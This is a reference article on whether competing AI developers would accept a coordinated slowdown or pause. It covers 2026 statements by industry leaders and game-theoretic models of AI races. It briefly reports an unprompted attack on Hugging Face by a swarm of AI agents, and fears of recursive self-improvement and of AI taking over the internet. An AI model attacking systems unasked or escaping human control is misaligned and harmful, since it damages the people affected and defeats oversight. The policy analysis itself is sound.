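# Predicting when AI developers would accept a coordinated slowdown or pause

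## What a coordinated slowdown is, and where developers stand on one

A coordinated slowdown in artificial intelligence (AI) is an arrangement in which two or more competing developers increase their models' capabilities more slowly, each because it expects the others to do the same under shared terms. The idea reached a wide public in 2023, when the signatories of an open letter called for a six-month halt to training the most powerful models. It returned in 2026, when the heads of several leading American AI companies supported some version of it. As of December 3, 2026, no group of developers had announced such an arrangement. Several companies signed an accord at the White House in September, but it concerns outside oversight of their work and does not limit how fast they develop AI.

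A frontier developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached. OpenAI, which Sam Altman runs, makes ChatGPT. Anthropic, under Dario Amodei, makes the Claude models and went public on November 19. Google DeepMind, which Demis Hassabis co-founded and chairs, makes Gemini. Meta, under Mark Zuckerberg, makes the Muse models. Elon Musk's xAI, now called SpaceXAI, makes Grok. The best-known Chinese developers include DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI, which makes Kimi.

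These companies race because a better model brings customers, and customers bring the investors who pay for the next, more expensive model. In *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, Lotz (2026) quotes Amodei as writing that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. President Donald Trump adds to the pressure by opposing a slowdown on the ground that "whoever wins AI wins", as Kumari (2026) reports in *AI slow down*.

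In the summer of 2026, some of the competing developers reconsidered a slowdown. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives two reasons. First, AI systems had begun to do a growing share of the work of building their successors. Researchers call this recursive self-improvement, and in its full form it needs no human at all. Second, in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents, AI programs that act on their own over many steps, attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without being asked to. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm, no better aligned with its makers' intentions, could take over the whole internet.

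### Slowdown, pause and pacing

A slowdown is a deliberate cut in the rate at which a developer raises the capability of its models. A pause is a halt to a stated activity, such as training or releasing new models, for a set time or until some condition holds. A pause does not always produce an equivalent slowdown, because other work can continue. Anthropic has delayed the pretraining of its next model, the long and expensive stage in which a model learns its basic abilities from a very large dataset, from November to January. If its models improve at a steady rate and no lost time is recovered, the six-week delay loses about 12 percent of a year's progress. But smaller internal research continues, and Amodei says it will recover part of the lost time, though far from all (UA.News, *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development*, 2026). The actual loss is therefore smaller, but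 nobody outside the company can say by how much.

The AI industry's term "pacing" came into general use in 2026. It means slowing capability gains so that safety work can keep up, without stopping training. Amodei wrote in September that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress".

A company that delays a finished model for more safety tests may still be developing the next one at full speed. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* therefore does not count release delays as pacing. Headlines rarely make this distinction, and a forecaster who treats every delayed launch as a slowdown will greatly overcount slowdowns.

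### Five rungs

Restraint among rivals can take at least five forms. From weakest to strongest:

1. *Unilateral pause.* One developer stops something whatever its rivals do.
2. *Parallel slowdown.* Several developers ease off at the same time, each for its own reasons and without an agreement.
3. *Conditional commitments.* Developers exchange promises to slow, each of which binds only if named rivals do the same or some other stated condition holds.
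4. *Verified agreement.* Developers accept common terms and let outsiders check that they keep them.
5. *Binding law or treaty.* A legislature, or several governments together, obliges every developer in its reach to comply.

Only the last three count as coordinated, because only they contain shared terms. The second can easily look coordinated, as it did in the summer of 2026. In August, after OpenAI and others had held work back, *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* (Siegler, 2026) compared the situation to a Formula 1 race under a yellow flag, when drivers slow behind a safety car and may not overtake. Siegler also noted that the drivers are obeying a rule, while the AI companies had no formal agreement.

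Forecasts of different forms of slowdown should never be compared or averaged. One forecaster might give a 90 percent chance that some American developer pauses a training run next year, while another gives a 3 percent chance of a treaty between the United States and China. These figures are invented, but forecasts this far apart do circulate under the single label of "an AI pause", and the two forecasters may not disagree about anything. A broader slowdown is also not always less likely than a narrower one. Congress could bind all American developers by statute before any two of them sign an agreement. Companies may prefer a statute, since a court could treat a private agreement among competitors as a cartel. OpenAI has asked members of Congress whether a joint slowdown would be legal, according to UA.News' *OpenAI 和 Anthropic 提议放缓人工智能的发展*, the fuller Chinese edition of the article.

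Accepting an agreement is also different from complying with it. A developer accepts an agreement when it signs or publicly commits to stated terms, and complies if its later conduct matches those terms, which outsiders may learn late or never. A government can also make a developer obey without its having accepted anything, as when American export controls took Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models offline for several weeks in the summer of 2026, which Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. This report is chiefly about acceptance, but compliance and compulsion bear on it because a company that expects its rivals to cheat, or expects a regulator to compel it anyway, will weigh the decision to sign differently.

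### From the 2023 letter to the employees' statement

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from powerful technologies, published its open letter in March 2023. The signatories asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable, and wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the companies did not act quickly. On the ladder, this is a verified agreement with a binding law as the fallback. No leading developer paused, and Musk, who had signed the letter, announced xAI that July.

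Amodei has since explained why he thought the idea made little sense then. He questioned what anyone would do with the extra time. The models of 2023 could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone very effectively, so studying their alignment was like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. He objected more to the proposal's timing than to its substance, and he thinks the objection no longer applies. He wrote that current models are rich material for safety research, and that an extra year or two spent on them could greatly reduce the risk.

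On June 4, 2026, Anthropic wrote that the world should have "the option to slow or temporarily pause" AI development, and said that its research arm, the Anthropic Institute, would work with others on the systems that a credible slowdown or pause would need. OpenAI had taken a different position a day earlier, arguing that rules and safeguards were ultimately for "democratic governments — not private companies acting alone" to determine. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported both positions. Around mid-2026, Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, also called for coordinated action "including slowing frontier development when needed". The Decoder found this call hard to square with the goals in the same post, which included building an automated AI researcher.

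In July, Hassabis proposed a standards body that would test frontier models across the industry, and other AI leaders endorsed the proposal.

On July 28 employees of the frontier companies published their own statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). Its 1,171 signatories wrote that each company and each country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone, and that the world lacks the technical and governance tools to control the pace of AI development across the whole frontier. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build those tools. Amodei signed, as did Pachocki, Meta AI's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer Jasjeet Sekhon.

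None of the signatories asked any company to slow down at that time. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, told Nolan that "they don't want a pause" but want the ability to have one later, with a third party's support. Some went further. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, commented that survival depends on coordinating to slow the race, since no single actor will stop by itself. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wanted the laboratories to start designing the mechanisms before the government got involved.

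### September 12 and the replies

Amodei's essay, published on Saturday, September 12, proposes three steps that he said need not happen strictly in order. First, every frontier company would admit embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors with employee-like access. Anthropic immediately committed to this step. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, with governments helping where the law is an obstacle. Third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, to the extent that compliance can be verified.

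He also said that democracies can slow down by no more than their lead over China, because past that point Chinese projects running at full speed would pull ahead. ChinaTalk estimates that lead at 6 to 7 months.

Musk, who had stayed out of the industry's earlier calls that year, wrote "Dario is right" about an hour later. At 12:30 p.m. Eastern time, Altman wrote "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier" and also committed OpenAI to admitting independent evaluators. At 7 p.m., Hassabis called the direction of the essay correct and said that the details needed working through. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, wrote that the whole sequence took nine hours and wondered whether the four men agreed on what "slow" means. That doubt remains justified, because endorsing an essay commits a developer to little, and none of the three who replied said how much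 to slow down or when to start.

Zuckerberg disagreed within days. He wrote that each laboratory has the responsibility and the incentive to slow its own work when safety requires it, because users will not want agents that ignore their instructions and the law holds companies responsible for harm. Mathur (2026) reports in *Zuckerberg says AI labs can self-regulate, rejects industry slowdown calls* that Meta had delayed its Muse model "for several months to focus on safety and security" without asking anyone else to wait. Zuckerberg favored independent evaluators and, instead of pacing, proposed that companies commit most of their computing power to serving users rather than to recursive self-improvement. Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, supported this proposal. Asianet Newsable's *META’s Zuckerberg, Wang Push Back On Calls To Slow AI Progress* quotes Wang describing a race toward self-improvement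 as among the riskiest paths to losing control of a model.

Meta shares the fear but rejects a coordinated slowdown. Its refusal matters because a slowdown that leaves out one strong competitor would let that competitor take the market. On October 13, when Meta's new models caught up with the leaders, Forlini (2026) argued in *Meta’s Muse models reach the AI frontier* that they had ended any hope of pacing, because a coordinated effort fails if one party does not comply. Rivals can sometimes tolerate a holdout that is small or far behind, so her rule is too strict as stated, but Meta is now neither small nor far behind.

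The responses from the United States and China, the two governments that matter most, were not encouraging. Trump rejected the proposal. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that China's state-run *Global Times* read it as an attempt to curb the country's AI development and keep an American monopoly. Berkowitz saw nobody in China having a similar moment of doubt.

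### The two texts of November 30

Amodei (2026) moved from a plan to a legal outline in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He proposed a federal law for frontier developers that would include risk assessments, outside testing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement and a rule for pacing capability. He suggested that the speed limit start with a wait of 60 to 90 days before a much more capable model may help build its successors. His preferred pacing rule would block the training or deployment of models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching gains in safety. He named no values for the thresholds, which he left to a qualified agency.

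In the same essay, Amodei wrote that stopping or pausing AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons were that authoritarian states must not build the technology first, that its benefits are great, and that he believes developers can build it safely. He added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. Yet he also announced the six-week pretraining delay, a pause in launches, and a 14-day wait before Anthropic uses any new frontier model in research that improves later ones.

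The contradiction is mostly verbal, because Amodei rejects a halt to AI development as a whole but practices halts to particular activities for stated periods. A forecasting question about whether Anthropic will "pause" could therefore resolve either way on the same facts. It is harder to tell how long the measures will last because, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, he presents them as experiments and not as permanent commitments.

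A few hours later Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, published OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They proposed two principles for common standards: evolving limits on how far the intelligence of AI systems may exceed that of people, and a requirement that developers demonstrate sufficient safeguards before crossing each capability threshold. The test at the first threshold would be monitorability, meaning whether people can still follow what a model is doing. They suggested measuring capability using perplexity, which reflects how well a language model predicts text, alongside other evaluations, and OpenAI promised to publish its own figures.

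According to UA.News, Pachocki has conceded that laboratories calculate perplexity in different ways, which makes their figures hard to compare. A company therefore cannot tell from a rival's published number whether the rival has crossed a shared limit on perplexity.

The post also contains the clearest public statement of why a developer would want an agreement. OpenAI's leaders wrote that the company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September "at a real competitive cost", and that it makes such decisions without knowing whether other laboratories follow comparable standards. They want shared standards so that cautious developers do not fall behind. But they named no penalty for companies that break the rules and gave government no role, although OpenAI had said in June that governments must ultimately decide.

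### Which rung each leader has endorsed

The placings below are an interpretation of public statements made up to December 3, 2026. They show the strongest form of restraint each leader has supported, which may be stricter than one he would sign.

| Leader | Strongest rung endorsed | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei, Anthropic | Binding law (5) for American frontier developers; coordination with China as a goal | No general halt; an agency sets the thresholds; the slowdown must not exceed the lead over China; chip export controls stay |
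| Altman, OpenAI | Between conditional commitments (3) and a verified agreement (4) | Common capability thresholds; proof of safeguards at each; embedded evaluators; no enforcer named |
| Hassabis, Google DeepMind | Verified agreement (4), in principle | A standards body tests models; he supports the direction of Amodei's plan and leaves the details open |
| Musk, xAI | Unclear | General agreement with Amodei, with no terms of his own |
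| Zuckerberg, Meta | Unilateral pause (1) | Each laboratory decides for itself; outside evaluators are welcome; no industry pact |
| Chinese developers | None on record | State media reject the American proposal |

Altman's position is the hardest to classify. His thresholds would bind OpenAI only as part of a shared standard, which makes them conditional in spirit, but he has not said which rivals must join or what OpenAI would do if they did. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reproduces a message in which he called the proposal a "high-level idea" whose details matter a lot. The classification of Hassabis is also generous, because a body that tests models slows developers only if it can also hold models back.

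No two of these leaders have endorsed the same terms. Amodei and Altman come closest to agreeing, since both would make further progress conditional on safeguards at successive capability thresholds. They differ on who should set the thresholds and who should punish a breach.

### Those who want a halt, and those who suspect a cartel

Some critics think all of this is too weak. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have a bill to ban AI systems too powerful for humans to control, and Casar responded to the November essay by saying that blog posts are nice and laws are better. AI safety experts in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* argued that Amodei's proposal would fail to stop the most dangerous advances. They disagree with him about whether careful engineering, given more time, can ensure the safety of a system far more intelligent than people. A slowdown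 is worthwhile if it can, but otherwise only delays the system's arrival.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, criticizes Amodei for asserting, with hardly any argument, that good practice can make the risks very small. He also objects that Anthropic induces others to race by racing to the front itself to set a good example. Mowshowitz nonetheless supports much of the legal program, including freedom for the states to go beyond federal law and undiminished liability for companies that cause harm. People who find pacing inadequate may therefore still help to pass the program.

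The opposite suspicion is regulatory capture, in which the leading companies shape the rules so that the burden falls on smaller competitors. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to Trump, has accused Anthropic of this since 2025. On September 12 he dared Anthropic and OpenAI to pace themselves without waiting for the government, and wrote that if they didn't, everyone would know the campaign was a bid for capture or an election stunt. Both companies have since stopped something at their own expense, which partly answers him. The founder Brivael Le Pogam objects to the regulator itself. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile account, reports his complaint that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but never about aligning the officials who would have the power to shut it off.

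Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, shares the distrust of Anthropic but draws the opposite conclusion. He agrees that commercial racing produces bad outcomes and wants rules to change the incentives, but he would not leave the pace to a company that is winning the race and was then preparing to sell its shares. Developers may also have a financial motive to slow down. Reed Albergotti, an editor at the news site Semafor, points out that each more capable model costs far more than the last, so a slower race would make it easier for investors to see how the laboratories will turn a profit. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells the laboratories their chips and would sell fewer in a slowdown, disagrees with both Amodei and Altman. He was due before the Senate Banking Committee on December 3, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*.

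The economist Alex Tabarrok doubts the charge of regulatory capture. He argues that real capture takes years and happens mostly in private, whereas this debate is taking place in front of a wary public, and that business loses influence over an issue as its political importance grows. His argument fits the debate so far, but it applies less well to the drafting of a statute, where the details get less attention. Amodei wants the law to cover only companies at or near the frontier, but he has not said at what level of computing power or capability it would begin to apply. The threshold a regulator sets will determine whether the law covers start-ups and the makers of openly available models, which would settle the question of capture.

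## When slowing down together pays better than racing

A developer has reason to sign a slowdown agreement if it expects to do better when everyone slows down than when everyone races, and if it trusts its rivals to slow down too. A developer that praises slowing down in public may still refuse to sign.

### One developer's decision

The model that follows is this reference's own illustration, with invented figures. Several developers compete for a prize worth V, the profits that will go to whichever of them pulls decisively ahead. One developer has a chance w of winning it. If all of them race, a catastrophe happens with probability r. It wipes out the prize and also does the developer a harm H, which could include lawsuits, seizure by the government or the deaths of the people who run the company. Racing is therefore worth

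(1 − r)wV − rH

If all the developers slow down, the probability of catastrophe falls to r′. Each pays a cost of delay, C, because revenue arrives later while the bills for chips and staff keep coming. Slowing is worth

(1 − r′)wV − r′H − C

The developer gains from an agreement when slowing is worth more than racing, which simplifies to

(r − r′)(wV + H) > C

The left side is the cut in risk multiplied by everything the developer stands to lose in a catastrophe. Suppose a developer has w = 0.3 and a prize of $1,000 billion, and a joint slowdown cuts the probability of catastrophe from 0.10 to 0.07. If H is zero, the developer has only its expected winnings to lose and should accept a delay costing up to $9 billion. If a catastrophe would also do it $1,000 billion of harm, the limit rises to $39 billion.

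This condition assumes that slowing doesn't change w, the developer's chance of winning, and the result is very sensitive to that assumption. If w falls from 0.30 to 0.28 and H is zero, slowing is worth $260.4 billion and racing $270 billion, so the developer loses $9.6 billion even before any cost of delay. Slowing breaks even only if w stays above about 0.29, so cutting the risk of catastrophe by three percentage points is worth about as much to the developer as one percentage point of w. If the developer also fears $1,000 billion of harm from a catastrophe (H), it would still gain $20.4 billion from slowing after the same fall in w.

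Amodei's case for pacing relies on w falling very little. AP's *The problem with slowing down AI* reports his argument that an international speed limit on recursive self-improvement would cut the pace from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" and give up relatively little. A developer that counts only its own profits would need that loss to be very small to accept the limit.

Forecasters can use different signals to estimate different terms. Revenue growth and spending commitments indicate V and C. A developer's lead over rivals, and how fast they are closing it, indicate w and how far it would fall. Incidents and test results help estimate r and r′. Pressure from staff lowers the net cost of delay, because a company that races against its researchers' wishes may lose them. Governments can change several terms at once: a competition lawsuit adds to C, stricter liability adds to H, and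 a deal with China helps keep w from falling.

An alarming incident makes an agreement more likely only if developers could use the extra time to make their models safer, because the incident raises r but the condition depends on r − r′. Amodei's objection to the pause proposed in 2023 was in effect that r′ was no lower than r at the time.

### When a rival might cheat

A developer must also consider that it or its rivals could sign an agreement to slow down and then keep racing in secret. Its payoff is S if all slow, D if it races while the others slow, R if all race, and L if it slows while the others race.

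In a prisoner's dilemma, a developer does better by racing while the others slow down (D) than by slowing down with them (S), and better by racing when the others race (R) than by slowing down alone (L). Racing is therefore each developer's best choice whatever the others do, so they all race and get R, although all would prefer S.

In an assurance game, S is larger than D. A developer wants to slow if it is sure its rivals will slow, and to race if it is sure they will race. Everyone slowing and everyone racing are both Nash equilibria, meaning that no player gains by changing its own choice alone. The game is also called a stag hunt, after hunters who must work together to catch a stag but can each catch a hare alone.

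The belief that a developer needs before it slows follows directly from the payoffs. If it gives probability q to its rivals slowing, then slowing is worth qS + (1 − q)L and racing is worth qD + (1 − q)R. Slowing is at least as good when

q ≥ (R − L) / ((S − D) + (R − L))

A developer loses R − L by slowing while the others race, and S − D by racing while the others keep their word to slow. Slowing is the better choice when the developer's estimated probability that the others will slow exceeds (R − L) / ((R − L) + (S − D)). With S = 10, D = 8, R = 5 and L = 1, this threshold is 4/6, or about 0.67. In a prisoner's dilemma, S − D is negative, so racing is better even if the developer is certain that the others will slow.

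A developer may trust each rival highly and still not slow down. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI each have four leading American rivals. Suppose one cheat is enough to spoil the agreement, and a developer gives each rival a 0.9 probability of slowing, independently of the others. The probability that all four slow is then 0.9⁴, or 0.66, just under the threshold. With three rivals it would be 0.73, and the developer would slow. Independence is a pessimistic assumption, because rivals that watch one another may all keep the agreement or all break it. If they always moved together, the probability would be 0.9.

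Monitoring can lower the threshold. If evaluators catch cheats early, the payoff from cheating (D) falls and the payoff from slowing while others cheat (L) rises. Cutting D to 6 and raising L to 3 lowers the threshold from 0.67 to 0.33.

The game a developer faces can depend on the size of H. The developer in the earlier example has a 0.3 chance at $1,000 billion, ignoring the cost of delay. Suppose this chance rises to 0.4 if it races while the others slow and falls to 0.2 if it slows while the others race, with a 0.09 probability of catastrophe in both cases. If H is zero, the payoffs in billions of dollars are S = 279, D = 364, R = 270 and L = 182, which is a prisoner's dilemma. Above an H of $4,250 billion, S exceeds D and the game becomes an assurance game. The developer then needs a q of 0.72 to slow when H is $5,000 billion, but only 0.10 when H is $8,000 billion. Above $8,800 billion,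 it would slow even if it were certain that the others would race.

Few companies have that much money to lose. H is that large mainly if the people in charge place a high value on their own lives or on other people's. A forecaster therefore has to consider what those people believe and care about, as well as their companies' finances.

### *Racing to the Precipice*

Most later models of AI races build on *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). In its model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability c between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest score, c − s, wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 0 in a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival wins safely. Here e is enmity, which ranges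 from 0 for teams that don't mind who wins to 1 for teams that find a rival's success as bad as a disaster. When µ is high, capability matters more than cutting corners in deciding who wins.

When no team knows any team's capability, even its own, the solution is simple. A team that cuts its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ, and winning instead of a rival is worth se to it. It also adds a risk of ε in the 1/n of cases in which it would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance at s = µ/(en), so the chance of disaster is 1 − µ/(en), or zero if µ is at least en. Armstrong and colleagues also solve the model for teams that know only their own capability and for teams that know everyone's. With e = 1 and µ = 2, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

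| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Its own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

More teams usually make the race more dangerous, because each has less to lose by cutting corners. The one exception is when teams know only their own capability and skill matters a great deal. Then only weak teams cut corners, and a weak team rarely wins against many others, so a larger field is safer. At µ = 10, the chance of disaster is 1.3 percent with two teams and 0.5 percent with five.

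More surprisingly, knowledge of capabilities makes the race more dangerous. When every team's capability is public, the leading team's safety level equals its lead over the runner-up divided by the enmity e, so it takes more risks when a rival is close behind. The race is always safest when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. Public knowledge can still be safer than private knowledge when enmity is low and skill matters little.

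The model has serious limits as a guide to whether developers would slow down. It shows how careless a race becomes, but gives the teams no option to pause or sign an agreement. Each team decides once, without reacting to the others, and all teams feel the same enmity. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) add, in their RAND study *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, that the model leaves out the incentives behind the teams' investment decisions. Armstrong and colleagues did expect that trust and mergers could move teams away from the dangerous equilibrium, but they warned that secrecy might hinder trust.

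### What later models change

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) supports the finding about the number of teams. It models firms that divide scarce resources between speed and safety on the way to artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that could do most human intellectual work. When a fixed pool of resources is split among more firms, resources move from safety to speed and the risk of doom rises. In the model, firms above a critical market size race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. These firms have a strong reason to welcome a joint halt, but they keep racing without one.

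Other models give the players the option to pause. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) imagine two states that either pause or race towards superintelligence, AI that greatly exceeds human abilities. Based on surveys of AI researchers, they assume that racing carries a 15 percent risk of losing control. They find four possible worlds. In Safe Harmony both states pause, and in Preemption both race. In Trust, an assurance game, each pauses if it expects the other to. In Subversion the leader pauses and the laggard races.

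Whether two states race, pause together or each pause alone depends on how bad losing control is compared with how good winning is. Suppose the winner takes everything and neither state is ahead. Under moderate uncertainty about whether either side can build superintelligence, the formulas imply that a joint pause becomes stable once losing control is 0.76 times as bad as winning is good, and that each state would pause alone at 2.2 times. If the states are surer of what it takes to build superintelligence, a pause is harder to reach, and these thresholds rise to 1.6 and 8.9.

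The state in the lead is also more willing to pause than its rival. Under the same moderate uncertainty, a state with a 73 percent chance of winning would join a pause however mild a loss of control might be, while its rival would join only if losing control were at least 1.6 times as bad as winning is good. Zuckerberg rejected a joint slowdown a month before Meta's models caught up with the leaders, which fits this pattern, although he gave other reasons. The study is a preprint that has not been peer-reviewed, and two of its seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which published the 2023 pause letter.

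The model in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) comes closest to the situation the companies describe. Two firms can change speed at any moment, between a full stop and a maximum. Safety knowledge advances at a steady rate g, a fraction of that maximum. There is no danger while the more capable firm stays within what safety knowledge can handle, but if it goes further, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. A firm's profits grow with its own capability at rate α and shrink with its rival's at the smaller rate β.

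Racing together instead of pacing together raises firms' profit growth by (1 − g)(α − β). If the hazard from racing is below this figure, only racing is an equilibrium. A firm that paces while its rival races gives up (1 − g)α of profit growth. If the hazard is above this larger figure, pacing is an equilibrium and perpetual racing is not. Between the two figures, either can happen. The firms in this model care only about their own profits, so pacing does not require leaders who worry about anyone else, though Fudenberg and Koh note that such concern would make pacing easier.

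In one of their examples, α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, which puts the two cutoffs at 0.5 and 1.0, and the hazard is 0.9. If the leader paces and its rival does the same after catching up, both stay safe permanently. But against a rival that never stops racing, a leader that paces for a while earns 0.3396 per unit of its starting profit, compared with 0.3448 if it races at once. That difference of only 1.5 percent is enough to make the leader race.

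In the pacing equilibrium, a firm that is behind keeps racing until it catches up, so the leader has to give up its whole lead. If capabilities are already too far ahead of safety knowledge, the leader prefers to keep racing. Waiting too long to agree can therefore make an agreement impossible.

Fudenberg and Koh's result on information differs from that of Armstrong and colleagues. When firms can hide their internal models until release, pacing becomes harder, because a firm that cheats can build a lead before its rival responds. Fudenberg and Koh conclude that embedded evaluators who reveal internal progress would make pacing possible in more circumstances. The two findings are compatible because they involve different uses of information. A team that can only cut corners will do so when it sees that a rival is close, whereas a firm that can also slow down will use the same information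 to check that its rival is slowing down too.

A firm that can see its rival's progress still may not know whether the rival will stop. In the companion study *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) assume that a firm that stops can never restart, and they vary how confident each firm is that the other is rational. When confidence is low, every equilibrium ends in disaster. When it is intermediate, the firms can either stop immediately or race forever. When it is high, two rational firms are very unlikely to race forever.

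### Which game the developers are in

Journalists and advocates of racing usually describe AI competition as a prisoner's dilemma. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, published in the summer of 2026, used the term because any laboratory that slowed alone would risk losing the race. That risk doesn't show which game the laboratories are in, because slowing alone is also worse than racing in an assurance game. The games differ only when a developer is sure that everyone else is slowing, in which case it would race in a prisoner's dilemma and slow down in an assurance game.

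*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, an online essay by a philosophy teacher, quotes two people who think that such a developer would cheat. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that breaking out of an agreement would bring such a large advantage that no agreement would be stable. Hunter Ash contrasts AI with nuclear weapons, which a country can build without using, so that the threat of retaliation deters others from using theirs. If building an AI and "firing" it are the same act, a country that has kept its promise has nothing to retaliate with. Ash concludes that deterrence fails unless the probability of doom is well above 50 percent.

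The essay's reply is that the figure depends on how bad doom is. If neither side builds superintelligence, both get zero. A side that builds alone gains W with probability 1 − p and loses X with probability p. Abstaining together is stable when p exceeds W/(W + X). If doom is as bad as winning is good, the threshold is Ash's 50 percent. If doom is nine times as bad, the threshold is 10 percent, and according to the essay, Amodei and Musk have both put the risk at 10 percent or more. A reader objected that a leader who expects superintelligence to cure ageing might value winning almost as much as survival. The threshold also doesn't carry over directly to a slowdown, which removes only part of the danger and gives up only part of the gain.

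Abraham and colleagues find a similar dividing line but don't take a side. In their model, two countries each choose a cautious or an accelerated path to AGI. The first to arrive gets a payoff of A and the other gets B, and both bear a cost c if either accelerates. A cautious country facing an accelerating one has a chance x, below one half, of arriving first. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if (0.5 − x)(A − B) is greater than c and an assurance game if it is smaller. With A = 10, B = 2 and x = 0.3, c has to exceed 1.6 before cooperation becomes stable. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, a later RAND study (Root, 2026), also finds that adding cumulative catastrophic risks to the model could create the conditions for cooperation.

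*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that harm does not deter racing, however large it is, because winner and loser suffer the same catastrophe. This is right for a developer whose rivals are certain to race. In the $1,000 billion example, if the risk is 0.10 whenever anyone races, H cancels out and racing beats slowing alone by $90 billion at any level of harm. But if the rivals are slowing, H does not cancel, because the developer's own decision to race creates the danger. Shared harm may therefore help hold an agreement together even if it does not make anyone slow first.

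Others question the assumptions behind the prisoner's dilemma. Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that if superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage, racing for it also risks war between great powers and loss of control. States that put survival first would then face what they call a trust dilemma, also known as an assurance game. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue in *Against racing to AGI* that advocates overestimate the gains from racing, and that racing makes the opponent more likely to race, an effect missing from a matrix that treats the opponent's choice as fixed.

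The assurance view is stronger for leaders who believe what Amodei and Musk have said about the risk and who weigh catastrophe far more heavily than winning. Nobody outside the companies can verify that leaders think this way, and a developer that planned to cheat would also call for a joint slowdown. The developers may also have different preferences. If one of the five American leaders would rather race while the others slow, and one racer is enough to spoil the agreement, the other four should set q near zero and race too, even if all four would keep their word. A forecaster can therefore learn more from the most reluctant developer that could still win than from the group's average opinion.

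## Why rivals who both want a slowdown may not settle on terms

Developers that would all gain from a slowdown still have to agree on what to limit, for how long, and who gives up more. A leader wants terms that preserve its lead, while a follower wants terms that let it catch up, so they can fail to agree even if neither plans to cheat. The most developed theory of such failures comes from the study of war, which tries to explain why states fight when fighting is costly and there should therefore be a settlement both sides prefer.

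### The deals both sides would accept

Suppose, with invented figures, that two developers compete for a prize worth 100. If they race, the leader can expect to get 60 and the follower 40, but each loses 6 to duplicated spending and added danger. The leader therefore expects 54 without an agreement, and this is its reservation payoff, the least it will accept. The follower's is 34. That leaves 12 to share, so any agreement that gives the leader between 54 and 66, and the follower the rest, leaves both at least as well off as racing would.

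Fearon showed in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) that, under very broad conditions, there are terms both sides would prefer to war when both know that fighting would bring them losses. The comparison with AI is imperfect, because war destroys things while a race also produces revenue and useful products. Much of what developers stand to lose by racing depends on how dangerous it is, and they estimate that danger very differently. If neither developer expects to lose anything by racing, a deal offers them no gains to share, so they have no reason to negotiate.

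### Fearon's three causes

Fearon, a political scientist, gives three reasons why rational parties might miss a deal in this range.

One reason is that each side has private information and an incentive to misrepresent it. A state knows more than its opponent about its own forces and its willingness to fight, and it can gain by exaggerating both. Similarly, an AI developer knows more than its rivals about its unreleased models, its training schedule, how long its money will last and how much its leaders really fear a catastrophe.

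Rivals may also fail to settle because of a commitment problem, in which a deal that would benefit everyone fails because one party would later gain by breaking it. A follower that catches up during a pause, even without cheating, has more bargaining power when the pause ends and can demand better terms than it agreed to. Secret racing is a separate problem that depends on enforcement after the deal is signed.

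The last cause is an indivisible stake, such as which of two princes sits on a throne. In AI, the equivalent would be reaching superintelligence first, if whoever does so takes everything. Fearon found this cause less convincing, because parties can usually make side payments, bring in other issues, take turns or draw lots. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an online essay that applies his argument to AI, also doubts this cause and treats commitment problems as the main one.

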